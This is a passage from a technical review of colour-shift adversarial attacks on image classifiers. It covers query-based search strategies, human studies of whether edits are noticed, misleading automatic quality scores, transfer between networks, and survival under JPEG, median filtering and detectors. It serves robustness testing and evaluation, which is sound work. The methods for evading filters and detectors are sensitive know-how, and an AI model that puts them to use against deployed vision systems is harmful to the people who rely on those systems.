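Yuan and colleagues ran the attack with parts removed to measure how much each part contributes. They altered the pictures using Inception-v3 and tested them on ResNet-18, which mislabels 16.1% of the originals. The gradient steps without the colour library raised this to 24.6%. The library without gradient steps or restarts raised it to 43.8%, and the full attack reached 57.7%. Most of the effect therefore comes from trying realistic colour schemes and keeping the best of 50. This is encouraging for testers who can query the target, because they could try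 the same colour schemes without gradients.

### Query attacks since 2025

Guided colour attacks that query the target still seem to be rare. *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes the wider group of attacks that change colour, rotation or style as hard to extend to black-box access. It cites one method that needs hundreds of thousands of queries, and another that needs up to 20,000 for targeted attacks but depends on an image generator for a particular subject, such as faces. Untargeted colour shifts are much easier, as the label-only attacks limited to 1,000 to 1,500 trials show.

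*Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (2026) also describes natural-looking attacks under strict black-box access as relatively underexplored. It discusses methods, most of them norm-bounded, that learn from substitute models and then adapt to the target through queries. A simple version for colour would rank a thousand recoloured pictures on a substitute and send the most promising ones to the target first.

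There is little evidence on which search algorithm to use. Zarzecki and Arabas (2026), in *Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, call the effect of this choice under-explored for score-based attacks. Roith, Bungert and Wacker (2025), in *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies*, compare several algorithms on norm-bounded attacks. Consensus-based optimisation, in which candidates drift towards an average that gives more weight to better ones, needed 494 queries on average for targeted attacks on CIFAR-10. Natural evolution strategies, which estimate a gradient from random samples, needed 1,823. However, consensus-based optimisation did worst on targeted ImageNet attacks, so an algorithm that does well on one task may do badly on a harder one.

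Their results also show that the way limits are enforced affects the number of queries. Another algorithm needed 984 queries on average when it could propose changes of any size, which were then cut down to the limit, and 840 when its settings could only produce permitted changes. Cutting proposals down makes many different candidates produce the same picture, so comparing them provides no information for the search. For a colour search, it is better to define the settings so that most combinations already satisfy the limits.

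### Choosing a method

The choice depends mainly on what the model returns and how many settings the attack has.

| Access to the target | Number of settings | Reasonable first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Labels or probabilities | Two or three | Grid within the limits |
| Labels only | Many | Random search with gradually widening limits |
| Probabilities | Many | Particle swarm or evolutionary search, scored by margin |
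| No queries | Any | Gradients of a substitute model |

The query budget can change this choice. An attacker limited to 50 queries per picture can't search a grid of 756 points, but could use a substitute model or a separate set of pictures to find the shifts that cause the most mistakes, then try those first. Hu and Shi's tests suggest that one fixed colour can do a lot of damage without any search. A magenta film at an intensity of 0.4 lowered ResNet-50's accuracy on 50,000 ImageNet pictures by 36.6 percentage points, to 49.3%.

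Once a search has found a successful shift, the tester can also use the model's labels to find a smaller one. The tester halves the shift, queries the model again, and keeps halving the interval between the largest shift known to fail and the smallest known to work. Ten queries narrow that interval to about a thousandth of the original shift. The result may not be the smallest successful shift, because the label can change more than once along the way, but it is often much milder than the first one found.

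When an attack has many colour settings and the attacker can see the classifier's probabilities, a random search on a few hundred pictures is worth running before building anything more complicated. It should have the same colour settings, limits and number of queries as the guided search. If the two succeed about equally often, random search is preferable because it is easier to reproduce and to run in batches.

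## Checking that people still see an ordinary picture

People can name the object in a picture correctly and still notice that someone has altered it, but papers on colour-shift attacks often treat these two judgements as one. Hosseini and Poovendran, for example, require only that people still see the same object, but also describe their pictures as natural-looking. They tested neither claim on people. Every colour-shift attack depends on people still naming the object correctly, but whether they notice the edit matters mainly when the attacker needs to stay hidden.

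### Can people still name the object?

There is little direct evidence on whether people still see an ordinary picture, and it comes from colour changes that were not chosen to fool a model. Van Dyck and Gruber (2020), in *Seeing eye-to-eye?*, taught 65 people to tell seven kinds of primate apart and then tested them on altered photographs. Their median accuracy was 85.7% on natural pictures and 81.0% under a full-strength red, green or blue overlay. The accuracy of ResNet-50, trained on the same examples, fell from 76.2% to 23.8%. Each condition had only 21 pictures, so the drop was one picture for people and eleven for ResNet-50.

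*Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) reports a laboratory test in which networks did better. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second and picked one of 16 everyday categories, such as dog, car or chair. People and three networks performed about equally well on greyscale pictures and on pictures with opponent colours. Telling a dog from a car probably takes less colour information than telling one monkey from another, so a naming test should use categories about as fine as those the model is meant to distinguish.

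*Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017) reports that removing colour caused an average accuracy loss of 4.81% for three networks and 1.88% for people. The loss for people was not statistically significant, but with only three observers, this is weak evidence that colour made no difference.

These results make it plausible that people can still name most recoloured objects. But an attack may try a thousand shifts and keep the one that makes the model misclassify the picture, and that shift could also make the letters on a sign disappear. The pictures an attack returns therefore need a separate check.

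### Three conditions for an unrestricted adversarial example

Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues set out a definition in *SCOOTER* that keeps naming and noticing apart. It starts from a picture that has exactly one correct label, which the model gives. An altered version, made without a norm limit on its pixels, is an unrestricted adversarial example if it meets three conditions:

1. **People give it the same name.** The label that most people choose for the altered picture is the one that most choose for the original.
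2. **The model gets it wrong.** Its label differs from the one that most people choose for the altered picture.
3. **It does not look modified.** People's average rating of how modified it looks is within a margin Δ of their average for real pictures.

Writing R for a person's rating, x for a real picture and x′ for an altered one, the last condition is

|average R(x′) − average R(x)| ≤ Δ.

People judge an altered picture against the dataset it came from, so it doesn't have to look like a good photograph. Many ImageNet pictures date from the early 2000s and have low resolution or yellow indoor lighting, so an altered picture with the same faults can pass.

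A picture of an obviously violet frog does not meet this definition, even if everyone calls it a frog. It still reveals a weakness in the model, so it is an adversarial example in the broader sense, which requires only the first two conditions.

### How the SCOOTER study worked

Fazlija and colleagues tested only whether people notice the edits. They ran a separate experiment for each of six attacks, with 346 participants in total. Three of the attacks change colour: the HSV random-shift attack, Natural Color Fool and cAdv. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (Bhattad, Chong and colleagues, 2019) introduced cAdv, which takes a network trained to colour greyscale photographs and steers it towards colours that fool the classifier. The other three, DiffAttack, AdvPP and ACA, use diffusion models, a type of image generator.

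The participants worked online for pay, and each experiment followed the same steps:

1. Participants read the digits in five colour-vision test images. One mistake disqualified them.
2. They read an explanation of what counts as modified, then had to spot the modified picture in at least five of six pairs.
3. They rated 106 pictures, one at a time, from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). Fifty were real and 50 came from the attack.
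4. The other six were attention checks: three badly corrupted photographs, and three pictures containing an instruction to choose a particular answer. Participants who failed two or more were excluded.

Screening left usable ratings from 74 of the 128 people invited to rate the HSV random-shift attack. Seventeen failed the colour-vision test, although everyone invited had reported normal colour vision. Some were probably just inattentive, because many participants never chose "I don't see a digit".

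The target model was a ResNet-50 adversarially trained against pixel changes of up to 4/255. The researchers attacked 2,966 ImageNet pictures, and participants rated only the altered versions that fooled the model. The success rates below are out of all 2,966 pictures.

| Attack | Success rate | Rating of altered pictures | Rating of real pictures | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSV random-shift attack | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
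| cAdv | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| Natural Color Fool | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |
| DiffAttack | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| AdvPP | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| ACA | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |

People could tell the altered pictures from real ones for every attack. Natural Color Fool, which takes its colours from real scenes, was the easiest to spot. A seventh attack, designed to transfer between models, was about as hard to spot as AdvPP, but it fooled the target model on only 3.6% of the pictures.

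### What lowers the success rates

The 14.2% for the HSV random-shift attack is far below the 88.9% that Shamsabadi and colleagues measured on an ordinary ResNet-50. Adversarial training is one possible reason. Another is that Fazlija and colleagues chose pictures that the model had classified correctly with high confidence, mostly the top three to five in each class, and these are the hardest to make it misclassify. They did this to avoid easy successes, but their figures probably understate how often the attacks would work on a random sample.

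The selection of pictures also affects the ratings. The HSV random-shift attack succeeded on 422 pictures and Natural Color Fool on 2,736, so viewers judged the two attacks on different sets. An attack that rarely succeeds may work mostly on pictures that need little change. It would be fairer to compare ratings only on pictures where both attacks succeeded.

The real pictures came from the same collection in every experiment, but their average rating was 1.03 when shown alongside pictures altered by Natural Color Fool and 0.59 alongside those altered by AdvPP. Subtle edits seem to make people suspicious of the real pictures too, so the gap between the ratings of real and altered pictures is more informative than the rating of the altered pictures alone.

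### Why a non-significant difference is not enough

Most experiments test whether two averages differ. In a small or noisy study, such a test can miss a large difference, so finding no significant difference between real and altered pictures doesn't show that people can't tell them apart.

Suppose eight people rate real pictures 0.5 points higher than altered ones on average, and the gap varies between people with a standard deviation of 0.9. An ordinary test gives a p-value of about 0.16, which is not significant. But the 90% confidence interval for the gap runs from −0.1 to 1.1, so the study is too small to tell whether the altered pictures are indistinguishable from real ones or obvious fakes.

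An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the attack. It starts by assuming that the gap is larger than the margin, and the attack passes only if the data rule that out. Fazlija and colleagues used a margin of 0.2 and the standard method, which consists of two one-sided tests:

- The first must rule out that altered pictures score more than 0.2 above real ones.
- The second must rule out that real pictures score more than 0.2 above altered ones.

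At the usual 5% significance level, this means checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −0.2 and 0.2. The study of eight people fails. A study of a thousand people with a gap of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.5 passes, because its interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.08. In an ordinary test, that gap would be statistically significant.

All six attacks failed the equivalence test because the data could not rule out that real pictures scored more than 0.2 higher. A small study can fail this test for lack of data, so failing doesn't by itself prove a difference. Here, though, the p-values were so close to 1 that the reverse test, for a gap larger than 0.2, would have been significant for every attack.

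The margin is based on chance variation in the ratings. The researchers repeatedly drew random groups of 50 participants from each of the colour experiments. In the experiment with the widest spread, the groups' average rating for real pictures ranged from 0.75 to 1.11, within 0.2 of the full average of 0.92. This variation is little guide to how large a gap matters to viewers, but a somewhat wider margin would not have changed any result, because even AdvPP's gap is more than five times the margin.

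An average can also hide a few bad pictures. If 6% of an attack's pictures were obvious fakes that scored −2, and the rest scored 0.92 like the real ones, the attack's average would be 0.06 × 2.92 ≈ 0.18 below that of the real pictures. With enough participants, the attack would still pass. A tester should therefore report the distribution of ratings as well as the average.

### An earlier study reached the opposite conclusion

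Bhattad and colleagues tested cAdv on people in 2019 and reported that participants found its pictures hard to distinguish from real ones. Workers saw a real and an altered picture for three seconds and chose the more realistic one. For the version of cAdv that Fazlija and colleagues later used, workers chose the altered picture 47.3% of the time. A rate of 50% would mean that they couldn't tell the two apart.

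However, there was no equivalence test. Each attack received at least 6,000 judgements, so if the judgements were independent, the standard error would be about 0.65 percentage points and 47.3% would be about four standard errors below 50%. Repeated answers from the same workers make the true uncertainty larger, but the workers probably did slightly better than chance.

The two pictures in a pair also seem to have shown different subjects. Workers chose cAdv's pictures of mergansers, a kind of duck, 65% of the time, but its pictures of photocopiers only 30% of the time. They showed the same preference when the changes were tiny pixel noise, choosing the ducks 75% of the time and the photocopiers 27%. Many workers must have been choosing the nicer photograph, which pulls the average towards 50% however the attack changes the colours.

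The two studies differ in other ways too. SCOOTER's participants had unlimited time, and the adversarially trained target may have forced cAdv to make larger changes. The contrast shows how much a claim that an edit is invisible depends on how researchers question participants.

### Automatic scores can mislead

Many papers use a computed quality score instead of human viewers. NIMA, for example, is a neural network that predicts how much people will like a photograph. It sees only the altered picture, so it can't judge how far the colours have moved. Shamsabadi and colleagues report these average scores for pictures made against ResNet-50, where higher is better:

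| Pictures | Unaltered | HSV random-shift attack | ColorFool without limits | ColorFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 5.02 | 5.05 | 5.24 | 5.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.91 | 5.01 | 5.05 | 5.04 |
| ImageNet | 5.23 | 4.80 | 5.24 | 5.24 |

ColorFool's images get higher NIMA scores than the unaltered photographs on all three datasets, though only by 0.01 on ImageNet. Removing the rules that protect skin, plants, water and sky makes almost no difference to the score. NIMA may give vivid colours higher scores, and it evidently doesn't lower the score when they appear in the wrong place.

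Scores that compare the altered picture with the original can contradict one another. HaarPSI compares mainly local patterns of light and dark, which a hue shift often preserves. In tests by Agarla and Cavallaro, the HSV random-shift attack had the best HaarPSI score of seven attacks on all four classifiers. The same attack had the worst ΔE76 score on one classifier, the second worst on two and the third worst on the other.

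The most striking failure involves the Fréchet distance. It uses a neural network to turn every picture into a list of features, then measures how far apart the real and altered collections are. A lower distance should mean more realistic pictures. Fazlija and colleagues calculated it with features from DINOv2:

| Attack | Human rating | Fréchet distance | Altered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | −0.52 | 1,865 | 241 |
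| HSV random-shift attack | −1.06 | 1,329 | 422 |
| ACA | −1.16 | 793 | 1,270 |
| DiffAttack | −1.39 | 696 | 1,341 |
| cAdv | −1.67 | 548 | 914 |
| Natural Color Fool | −1.69 | 147 | 2,736 |

The Fréchet distance ranks the six attacks in exactly the opposite order from people. This may be partly because there are few pictures, since the distance tends to be too high for small collections. The choice of DINOv2 may also matter. The predictions of its largest version hardly changed under the random hue shifts of Zimmerli and colleagues, and a distance computed from features that are barely sensitive to colour can't detect colours that look wrong.

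Fazlija and colleagues also tested how well 15 scores match people's judgements of individual pictures, including PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS, the three measures that limit the particle-swarm attack. They used rank correlation, which is 1 if a score orders the pictures as people do and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The best score, TOPIQ, had a correlation of 0.46 for the HSV random-shift attack but −0.06 for cAdv. SSIM reached only 0.07 for the HSV attack, and no score exceeded 0.15 for Natural Color Fool. Limiting PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS can keep changes small, but it doesn't show that people won't notice them.

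GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model from 2024, did better on colour attacks. The researchers gave it nearly the same instructions as the human participants. It flagged as modified 89.1% of the pictures from the HSV random-shift attack and 94.7% of those from Natural Color Fool, and it rated 95.8% of the real pictures as real. But it caught only 29.5% of AdvPP's pictures, so passing this check is weak evidence that a picture is unmodified.

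### When a noticed edit arouses no suspicion

Defenders of colour attacks can argue that a viewer may notice a filter without suspecting an attack, because warm tints, faded colours and boosted saturation are common on social media. Agarla and Cavallaro build GLoFool partly from such filters, which they describe as making pictures more appealing.

The SCOOTER ratings don't refute this reply. Participants had to count Instagram and Snapchat filters as modifications, along with greyscale conversion and unusual colouring. They also knew they were looking for edits, because the study's title was a question about how good they were at detecting modified images. A photograph with a sepia filter could therefore get the same low rating as one with a green face.

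Whether a colour-shifted picture looks ordinary depends on where it will appear. A tinted holiday photo looks ordinary on a social network, but the same tint would stand out in a passport photograph or a frame from a traffic camera. To test this, a researcher could mix the attacked pictures with typical ones from the intended setting, including filtered ones, and ask people which look out of place.

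A noticeable colour change also doesn't necessarily make an object hard to recognise. An ordinary vision transformer, ViT-B/16, correctly labelled 91.6% of Natural Color Fool's successful pictures and 95.5% of those from the HSV random-shift attack, compared with 99.2% of the originals. This suggests most of the objects were still clear, though testing another network is a poor substitute for asking people.

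### Classes that colour defines

Some objects, like the lemon that turns green, change their correct label when their colour changes. If a system sorts tomatoes by ripeness and an attack turns a red tomato green, "unripe" becomes the correct label.

*Assessing The Importance Of Colours For CNNs In Object Recognition* (2020) cites experiments by Tanaka and Presnell in which colour helped people recognise objects with a typical colour, such as fruit, but had little effect on how well they recognised man-made objects such as airplanes. The ten CIFAR-10 classes are four kinds of vehicle and six broad groups of animals, and none depends on a particular colour. The assumption that shape determines the label is safer on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet, which has many narrower classes.

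ImageNet has separate classes for the goldfinch, which is mostly yellow, and the indigo bunting, a small blue bird. Rotating the hue by 180 degrees makes the goldfinch blue, and many people would then agree with a model that labels it an indigo bunting. A bird expert might still recognise the goldfinch from its wing markings, so the correct label depends partly on who the tester asks.

A colour shift can also leave an image with no correct class. ImageNet includes Granny Smith apples but has no class for red apples, so a Granny Smith that turns red no longer fits any class properly.

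Whether a colour shift changes the correct label for a traffic light depends on the task. A classifier that only has to recognise a traffic light should do so whatever colour is lit. If the task is to tell stop from go, turning the top lamp green makes the correct label unclear, because the lamp's position means stop and its colour means go. People may disagree about such a picture, so a tester should leave it out of the success rate.

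One way to find colour-defined classes is to ask people to name unattacked pictures shown in greyscale. A large drop in accuracy for a class suggests that its label depends on colour. Bhattad and colleagues' colourisation network offers a hint with less work. It predicts grey for a road with high confidence, but its colour predictions for an umbrella have low confidence. But a predictable colour doesn't always define the object, since blue grass would still be grass.

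### A checking procedure and its cost

A tester can check both naming and noticing with a few hundred pictures:

1. **Separate the colour-defined classes.** Report their results on their own, or fix the hue for them.
2. **Draw a random sample.** Take 300 pictures from the saved files that fooled the model. Choosing the best-looking ones would defeat the purpose, and Fazlija and colleagues suspect that some published examples were chosen in this way.
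3. **Ask people to name the object.** Show each altered picture to five people with normal colour vision, and don't mention edits. Offer the true label, the model's wrong label, three similar classes and "something else". For narrow classes such as bird species, include example photographs of each option.
4. **Do the same with the originals.** Use five different people for each picture, so that nobody sees both versions. Count a success only if most people give both versions the true label.
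5. **Ask new participants to rate how modified the pictures look.** This step is necessary only for a claim that people won't notice the edit. Follow SCOOTER's screening and run an equivalence test.

We can then use the naming results to correct the attack's success rate. Suppose an attack fools the model on 94% of the pictures it originally classified correctly, and 276 of the 300 sampled successes (92%) pass the naming check. The corrected success rate is 0.94 × 0.92 ≈ 86%. With a sample of 300, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 84% to 89%.

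The noticing study is the most expensive part:

| Check | Size | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Naming | 600 pictures, five answers each | £75 |
| Screening with GPT-4o | 2,966 pictures | $4.90 |
| Noticing | 50 participants, 100 rated pictures each | £215 |

The naming estimate assumes ten seconds per answer and pay of £9 an hour, before platform fees and screening. The other two figures come from Fazlija and colleagues, who used GPT-4o prices from June 2025 and included payments to people who failed a check. If GPT-4o flags most of a colour attack's pictures, human viewers will probably notice them too, and the tester can save the £215. Fazlija and colleagues have published their pictures and ratings, so a tester who prefers a newer model can first check how closely its ratings match people's.

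## Comparing colour shifts with norm-bounded attacks

Norm-bounded attacks usually don't need people to check that the object is still recognisable, because a limit such as 8/255 per colour channel keeps the change too small to hide it. Colour shifts often exceed that limit many times over. Papers on colour attacks report that colour-shifted images fool unfamiliar models more often than norm-bounded ones and survive filters better, but the larger changes may partly explain this.

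### Converting a hue shift to a norm

The colour wheel has six sectors of 60 degrees. Within a sector, one channel stays at the pixel's highest value, another stays at its lowest, and the third moves between them at a steady rate. The gap between highest and lowest is value times saturation, so a hue shift of d degrees within one sector changes a single channel by

V × S × d / 60.

| Pixel | V | S | Change from a 10-degree shift | Largest hue shift within 8/255 |
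|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure red | 1 | 1 | 42.5/255 | 1.9 degrees |
| Orange-brown | 0.8 | 0.75 | 25.5/255 | 3.1 degrees |
| Dull colour | 0.6 | 0.2 | 5.1/255 | 15.7 degrees |
| Grey | any | 0 | 0 | no limit |

A hue shift of only 10 degrees changes one channel of a pure red pixel by more than five times the usual L∞ limit. If an image contains one bright red tail light, the hue of the whole image can shift by less than 2 degrees under that limit, even if every other colour is dull. For shifts between 120 and 180 degrees in either direction, at least one channel of each pixel changes by the full V × S.

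A small increase in saturation also reaches the limit. With value V fixed, raising saturation by δS lowers a pixel's smallest channel by V × δS, so the limit allows a bright pixel's saturation to rise by only about 0.03. The saturation range of the HSV random-shift attack exceeds 0.03 after about 30 of its 1,000 trials.

The L2 norm can rank two changes in the opposite order from the L∞ norm. Suppose a 224 by 224 pixel picture has the dull colour from the table everywhere except for one pure red pixel. A 10-degree hue shift breaks the L∞ limit because of that pixel, but its L2 norm is only about 4.5. Noise that changes every channel value by 8/255 stays within the L∞ limit but has an L2 norm of 12.2.

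### Two settings against 150,528

The HSV random-shift attack sets two numbers per picture, while a norm-bounded attack on a 224×224 colour picture can set 150,528, each only slightly. *GreedyPixel* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 1,000 pictures from AutoAttack, a standard set of strong norm-bounded attacks, about 70% of the changes were at the limit, up or down, so such an attack mostly sets the direction of each change.

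A rough calculation shows how much those choices matter. For small changes, the effect on the correct class's score is about

g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + …,

where δᵢ is the change to the i-th number and gᵢ is the gradient there. Suppose every gradient has the same size g but a random sign. An attacker who knows the signs can make every term lower the score, for a total of 150,528 × 8/255 × g, or about 4,700g. A colour shift that adds s to the red channel of every pixel changes 50,176 numbers in the same direction, so most of the terms cancel and the typical total is √50,176 × s × g = 224sg. Even with s at its maximum of 1, that is about a twentieth of the effect.

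Colour shifts do fool real networks, so this account must be incomplete. The gradients may point the same way over large areas, which would mean the network responds to overall colour, or a large shift may have effects that the linear formula misses. In either case, a colour shift tests for a different weakness from the one noise exploits.

Some norm-bounded attacks come close to recolouring. *Superpixel Attack* (Oe, Yamamura and colleagues, 2025) divides the picture into superpixels, patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. It raises or lowers one colour channel across a patch by 4/255 and keeps the change if it brings the model closer to a mistake. This is essentially a faint colour shift by region. Compact patches with little colour variation worked best.

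### ColorFool against four gradient attacks

Shamsabadi and colleagues compared ColorFool with four attacks that keep some norm small and use the gradients of the attacked model:

- **BIM**, the basic iterative method, takes repeated small steps in the direction given by the signs of the gradient, and clips the result to an L∞ limit.
- **TI-BIM**, a translation-invariant version of BIM, smooths the gradient before each step so that the picture transfers better.
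- **DeepFool** treats the boundary between two labels as flat, steps to its nearest point, and repeats until the label changes. It aims for the smallest L2 norm.
- **SparseFool** builds on DeepFool but tries to change only a few pixels.

Colour shifts had no clear advantage in fooling the model under attack. Across three datasets and three classifiers, SparseFool changed the label of at least 98.7% of pictures, while ColorFool changed the label of between 91.7% and 100%.

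The argument for colour shifts depends more on transfer between classifiers. The next table shows how often images made to fool one CIFAR-10 classifier changed the label another classifier had given the original image. AlexNet, from 2012, is the oldest and least accurate of the three classifiers.

| Made against → tested on | BIM | TI-BIM | DeepFool | SparseFool | HSV random-shift attack | ColorFool |
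|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 → AlexNet | 2.2% | 13.8% | 7.6% | 21.6% | 70.5% | 69.6% |
| ResNet-50 → AlexNet | 2.1% | 17.3% | 6.4% | 18.6% | 70.4% | 64.1% |
| ResNet-18 → ResNet-50 | 7.8% | 8.3% | 23.4% | 35.3% | 33.9% | 41.5% |
| ResNet-50 → ResNet-18 | 9.5% | 15.3% | 22.6% | 40.8% | 42.9% | 25.4% |
| AlexNet → ResNet-18 | 1.3% | 34.9% | 2.4% | 15.1% | 19.1% | 5.5% |
| AlexNet → ResNet-50 | 1.4% | 31.5% | 2.0% | 13.0% | 15.5% | 5.9% |

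Shamsabadi and colleagues emphasise the result in the top row, where ColorFool succeeds on 70% of pictures and TI-BIM on 14%. But when the attack is built on AlexNet and tested on ResNet-18, TI-BIM succeeds on 34.9% and ColorFool on 5.5%. SparseFool transfers between the two ResNets about as well as the colour attacks do. ColorFool therefore transfers better than norm-bounded attacks mainly when the attack is tested on AlexNet.

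AlexNet may be very sensitive to colour. The HSV random-shift attack, ColorFool and ColorFool without its region limits choose colours differently, yet pictures made with each of them against a ResNet also change AlexNet's label 64% to 70% of the time. That sensitivity would also explain why pictures made against AlexNet work poorly on a ResNet. ColorFool's search ends early on AlexNet, while the tints are still faint, and such faint tints rarely change a ResNet's label.

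### Filters, denoising and detectors

A uniform colour shift passes through many filters almost unchanged. For example, a 3 × 3 median filter replaces each value with the middle one of the nine values in the square centred on it. Adding 0.1 to every pixel also adds 0.1 to the middle value, so the tint remains. But if an attack changes only one pixel in a flat area, the filter removes the change. JPEG compression similarly loses fine detail more readily than the average colour of a block.

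Shamsabadi and colleagues tried median filters, JPEG compression and fewer brightness levels, and recorded the result for whichever worked best against each attack. With filtering, the classifiers recovered the original label on around 70% of the DeepFool and SparseFool images. The colour attacks still succeeded more than 60% of the time on every dataset and classifier.

Jiang and colleagues ran a similar test with their particle-swarm attack. They used uniform RGB shifts, so the test doesn't directly show that a pure hue shift would survive. On ImageNet, they also tried super-resolution, in which a network rebuilds the picture at higher resolution, and diffusion denoising, which adds random noise and then uses an image generator to remove that noise along with the attacker's changes.

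| Attack | No filter | JPEG | Median | Super-resolution | Diffusion denoising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle swarm, RGB shift | 96.5% | 95.5% | 93.4% | 93.8% | 94.0% |
| PGD (gradients) | 98.0% | 91.6% | 83.1% | 81.7% | 65.9% |
| NES (queries) | 96.7% | 88.1% | 89.2% | 85.8% | 81.3% |
| NAttack (queries) | 94.3% | 82.1% | 80.9% | 71.1% | 75.1% |
| Spatial shifts (gradients) | 100.0% | 50.9% | 21.7% | 42.8% | 80.1% |

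PGD (projected gradient descent) is a close relative of BIM. NES and NAttack are query-based norm-bounded attacks with the same budget as the swarm, 4,000 queries. The last attack moves pixels slightly instead of changing their values. Its 21.7% figure after median filtering is below the classifier's 30.5% error rate on unattacked filtered pictures, so Jiang and colleagues probably left out pictures that the model already misclassified.

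The colour shift survives best under every filter, but the gap is small for JPEG, where PGD still succeeds on 91.6% of pictures. DeepFool did much worse in the ColorFool experiment, probably because it stops just after the label changes, so a tiny disturbance can change it back. PGD usually uses the rest of its limit to make the mistake harder to reverse. How far an attack pushes past the decision boundary may matter as much as whether it uses colour or noise.

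*TRAIL* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports much lower survival under JPEG compression than the other two studies. Images from the HSV random-shift attack fooled the undefended MobileNet-v2 92.2% of the time, but only 14.0% succeeded under compression. For ColorFool, the rates were 65.0% and 19.6%. Drops this large are hard to reconcile with the other two studies unless the defended classifier was a different network, in which case the figures also reflect how well the attacks transfer between networks.

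Colour shifts are also harder to detect. Shamsabadi and colleagues used a detector that compares the model's probabilities before and after filtering and raises an alarm if they differ too much, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. Among adversarial pictures of places made to fool ResNet-50, it caught 95% of those made with BIM and 99% of those made with DeepFool, but only 27% of those made with the HSV random-shift attack and 25% of those made with ColorFool. This is not really separate evidence, because a picture that keeps its wrong label after filtering is likely to pass this detector as well.

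Jiang and colleagues tested a detector that analyses an image's spatial frequencies. On ImageNet, its detection accuracy was 97.0% for PGD and 34.3% for the colour shift. They don't give a false-alarm rate, so 34.3% could be better or worse than guessing.

### How fair are the comparisons?

Mahmood and Rathbun argue that success rates are comparable only if the attackers have the same knowledge and face the same constraints. The ColorFool comparison meets neither condition, because the four other attacks had access to gradients and had to keep a norm small, while ColorFool had access only to labels and had no norm limit.

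The difference in size is clearest in the particle-swarm experiment, where the 20-decibel limit allows roughly three times the root-mean-square change of noise at 8/255. A norm-bounded attack allowed that much change would probably also fool more models and survive more filtering.

Equal norms would not be fair either, since people seem to tolerate a strong tint better than equally strong noise. The comparison should instead equalise how noticeable the changes are to people. A tester could have people rate both kinds of picture, as in *SCOOTER*, and compare success rates among pictures with similar ratings. I know of no better common scale, and neither ColorFool's comparison nor the swarm's used one.

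Access to gradients helped on the attacked model but may have hurt transfer to other models. Shamsabadi and colleagues suggest that an attack like BIM fits its noise so closely to one network's weights that it has little effect on another, whereas random colours can't overfit in this way. A norm-bounded query attack would have been a closer comparison. Square Attack, which became the usual choice, appeared four days after ColorFool in November 2019. Jiang and colleagues later included two norm-bounded query attacks, NES and NAttack, in their comparison with filtering.

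The defence in ColorFool's last experiment also favours colour. Shamsabadi and colleagues trained a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10 with a loss that pushes the classes apart inside the network, and then added adversarial training on BIM pictures:

| Training | BIM | DeepFool | HSV random-shift attack | ColorFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.9% | 85.5% | 86.7% | 99.4% |
| Classes pushed apart | 56.0% | 78.4% | 89.6% | 100% |
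| Classes pushed apart, plus BIM pictures | 50.0% | 66.5% | 96.6% | 99.9% |

As expected, training on BIM pictures helps against BIM and not against colour shifts. But the HSV random-shift attack actually became more successful as the defence grew stronger. Hsiung and colleagues found a similar pattern on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. Their hue search fooled an ordinary network on 2.4% of the pictures it had classified correctly, and an adversarially trained one on 4.0%. For brightness, the figures were 3.4% and 14.9%. Making a network more resistant to noise may therefore make it somewhat less resistant to smooth changes.

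### The missing control for transfer

None of these transfer experiments includes random colour shifts chosen without checking whether they fool a model, so a high transfer rate could mean either that the attack found a weakness the two models share or only that the second model makes mistakes on strongly tinted pictures in general.

Xue and colleagues' results point towards general mistakes, at least for the HSV random-shift attack. They made pictures against three different networks and measured the error rates of others on the same 1,000 ImageNet photographs:

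| Pictures | Inception-v3 | DenseNet-161 | ResNet-152 | EfficientNet-B7 | Swin-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 19.9% | 5.7% | 5.7% | 14.3% | 3.8% |
| Made against MobileNet-v2 | 32.2% | 29.1% | 27.8% | 30.1% | 15.9% |
| Made against ResNet-50 | 30.9% | 30.5% | 28.2% | 30.1% | 17.3% |
| Made against ViT-B/32 | 31.3% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 30.7% | 16.9% |

For colour-shift attacks, the choice of model to develop the attack against makes almost no difference. ResNet-152 does about as badly on pictures made against a vision transformer as on those made against the closely related ResNet-50. With DiffAttack, which uses gradients and an image generator, ResNet-152's error rate was 80.7% on pictures made against ResNet-50 but 59.9% on those made against the transformer. One would expect this gap if DiffAttack exploits weaknesses that similar networks share.

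In the closest thing to a control, Zimmerli and colleagues found that a single random hue shift changed 14.6% of a ResNet-50's correct answers. The HSV pictures in the table raise ResNet-152's error rate by about 22 percentage points. The networks and photographs differ, and the attack also changes saturation, but random colour shifts may account for a good part of the attack's transfer.

A proper control is cheap:

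1. Run the attack on the first model and save the successful shift for each picture.
2. Shuffle the shifts, so that each picture gets one that worked on a different picture.
3. Test both sets of pictures on the second model, using only originals that it classified correctly.

Shuffling the colour shifts among the pictures keeps the same mixture of mild and strong shifts. If the matched shifts fool the second model on 30% of pictures and the shuffled ones on 25%, matching shifts to pictures adds only 5 percentage points. For ColorFool, the tester can instead draw new random colours at the trial number where the attack succeeded. For a norm-bounded attack, the control is random noise of the same norm.

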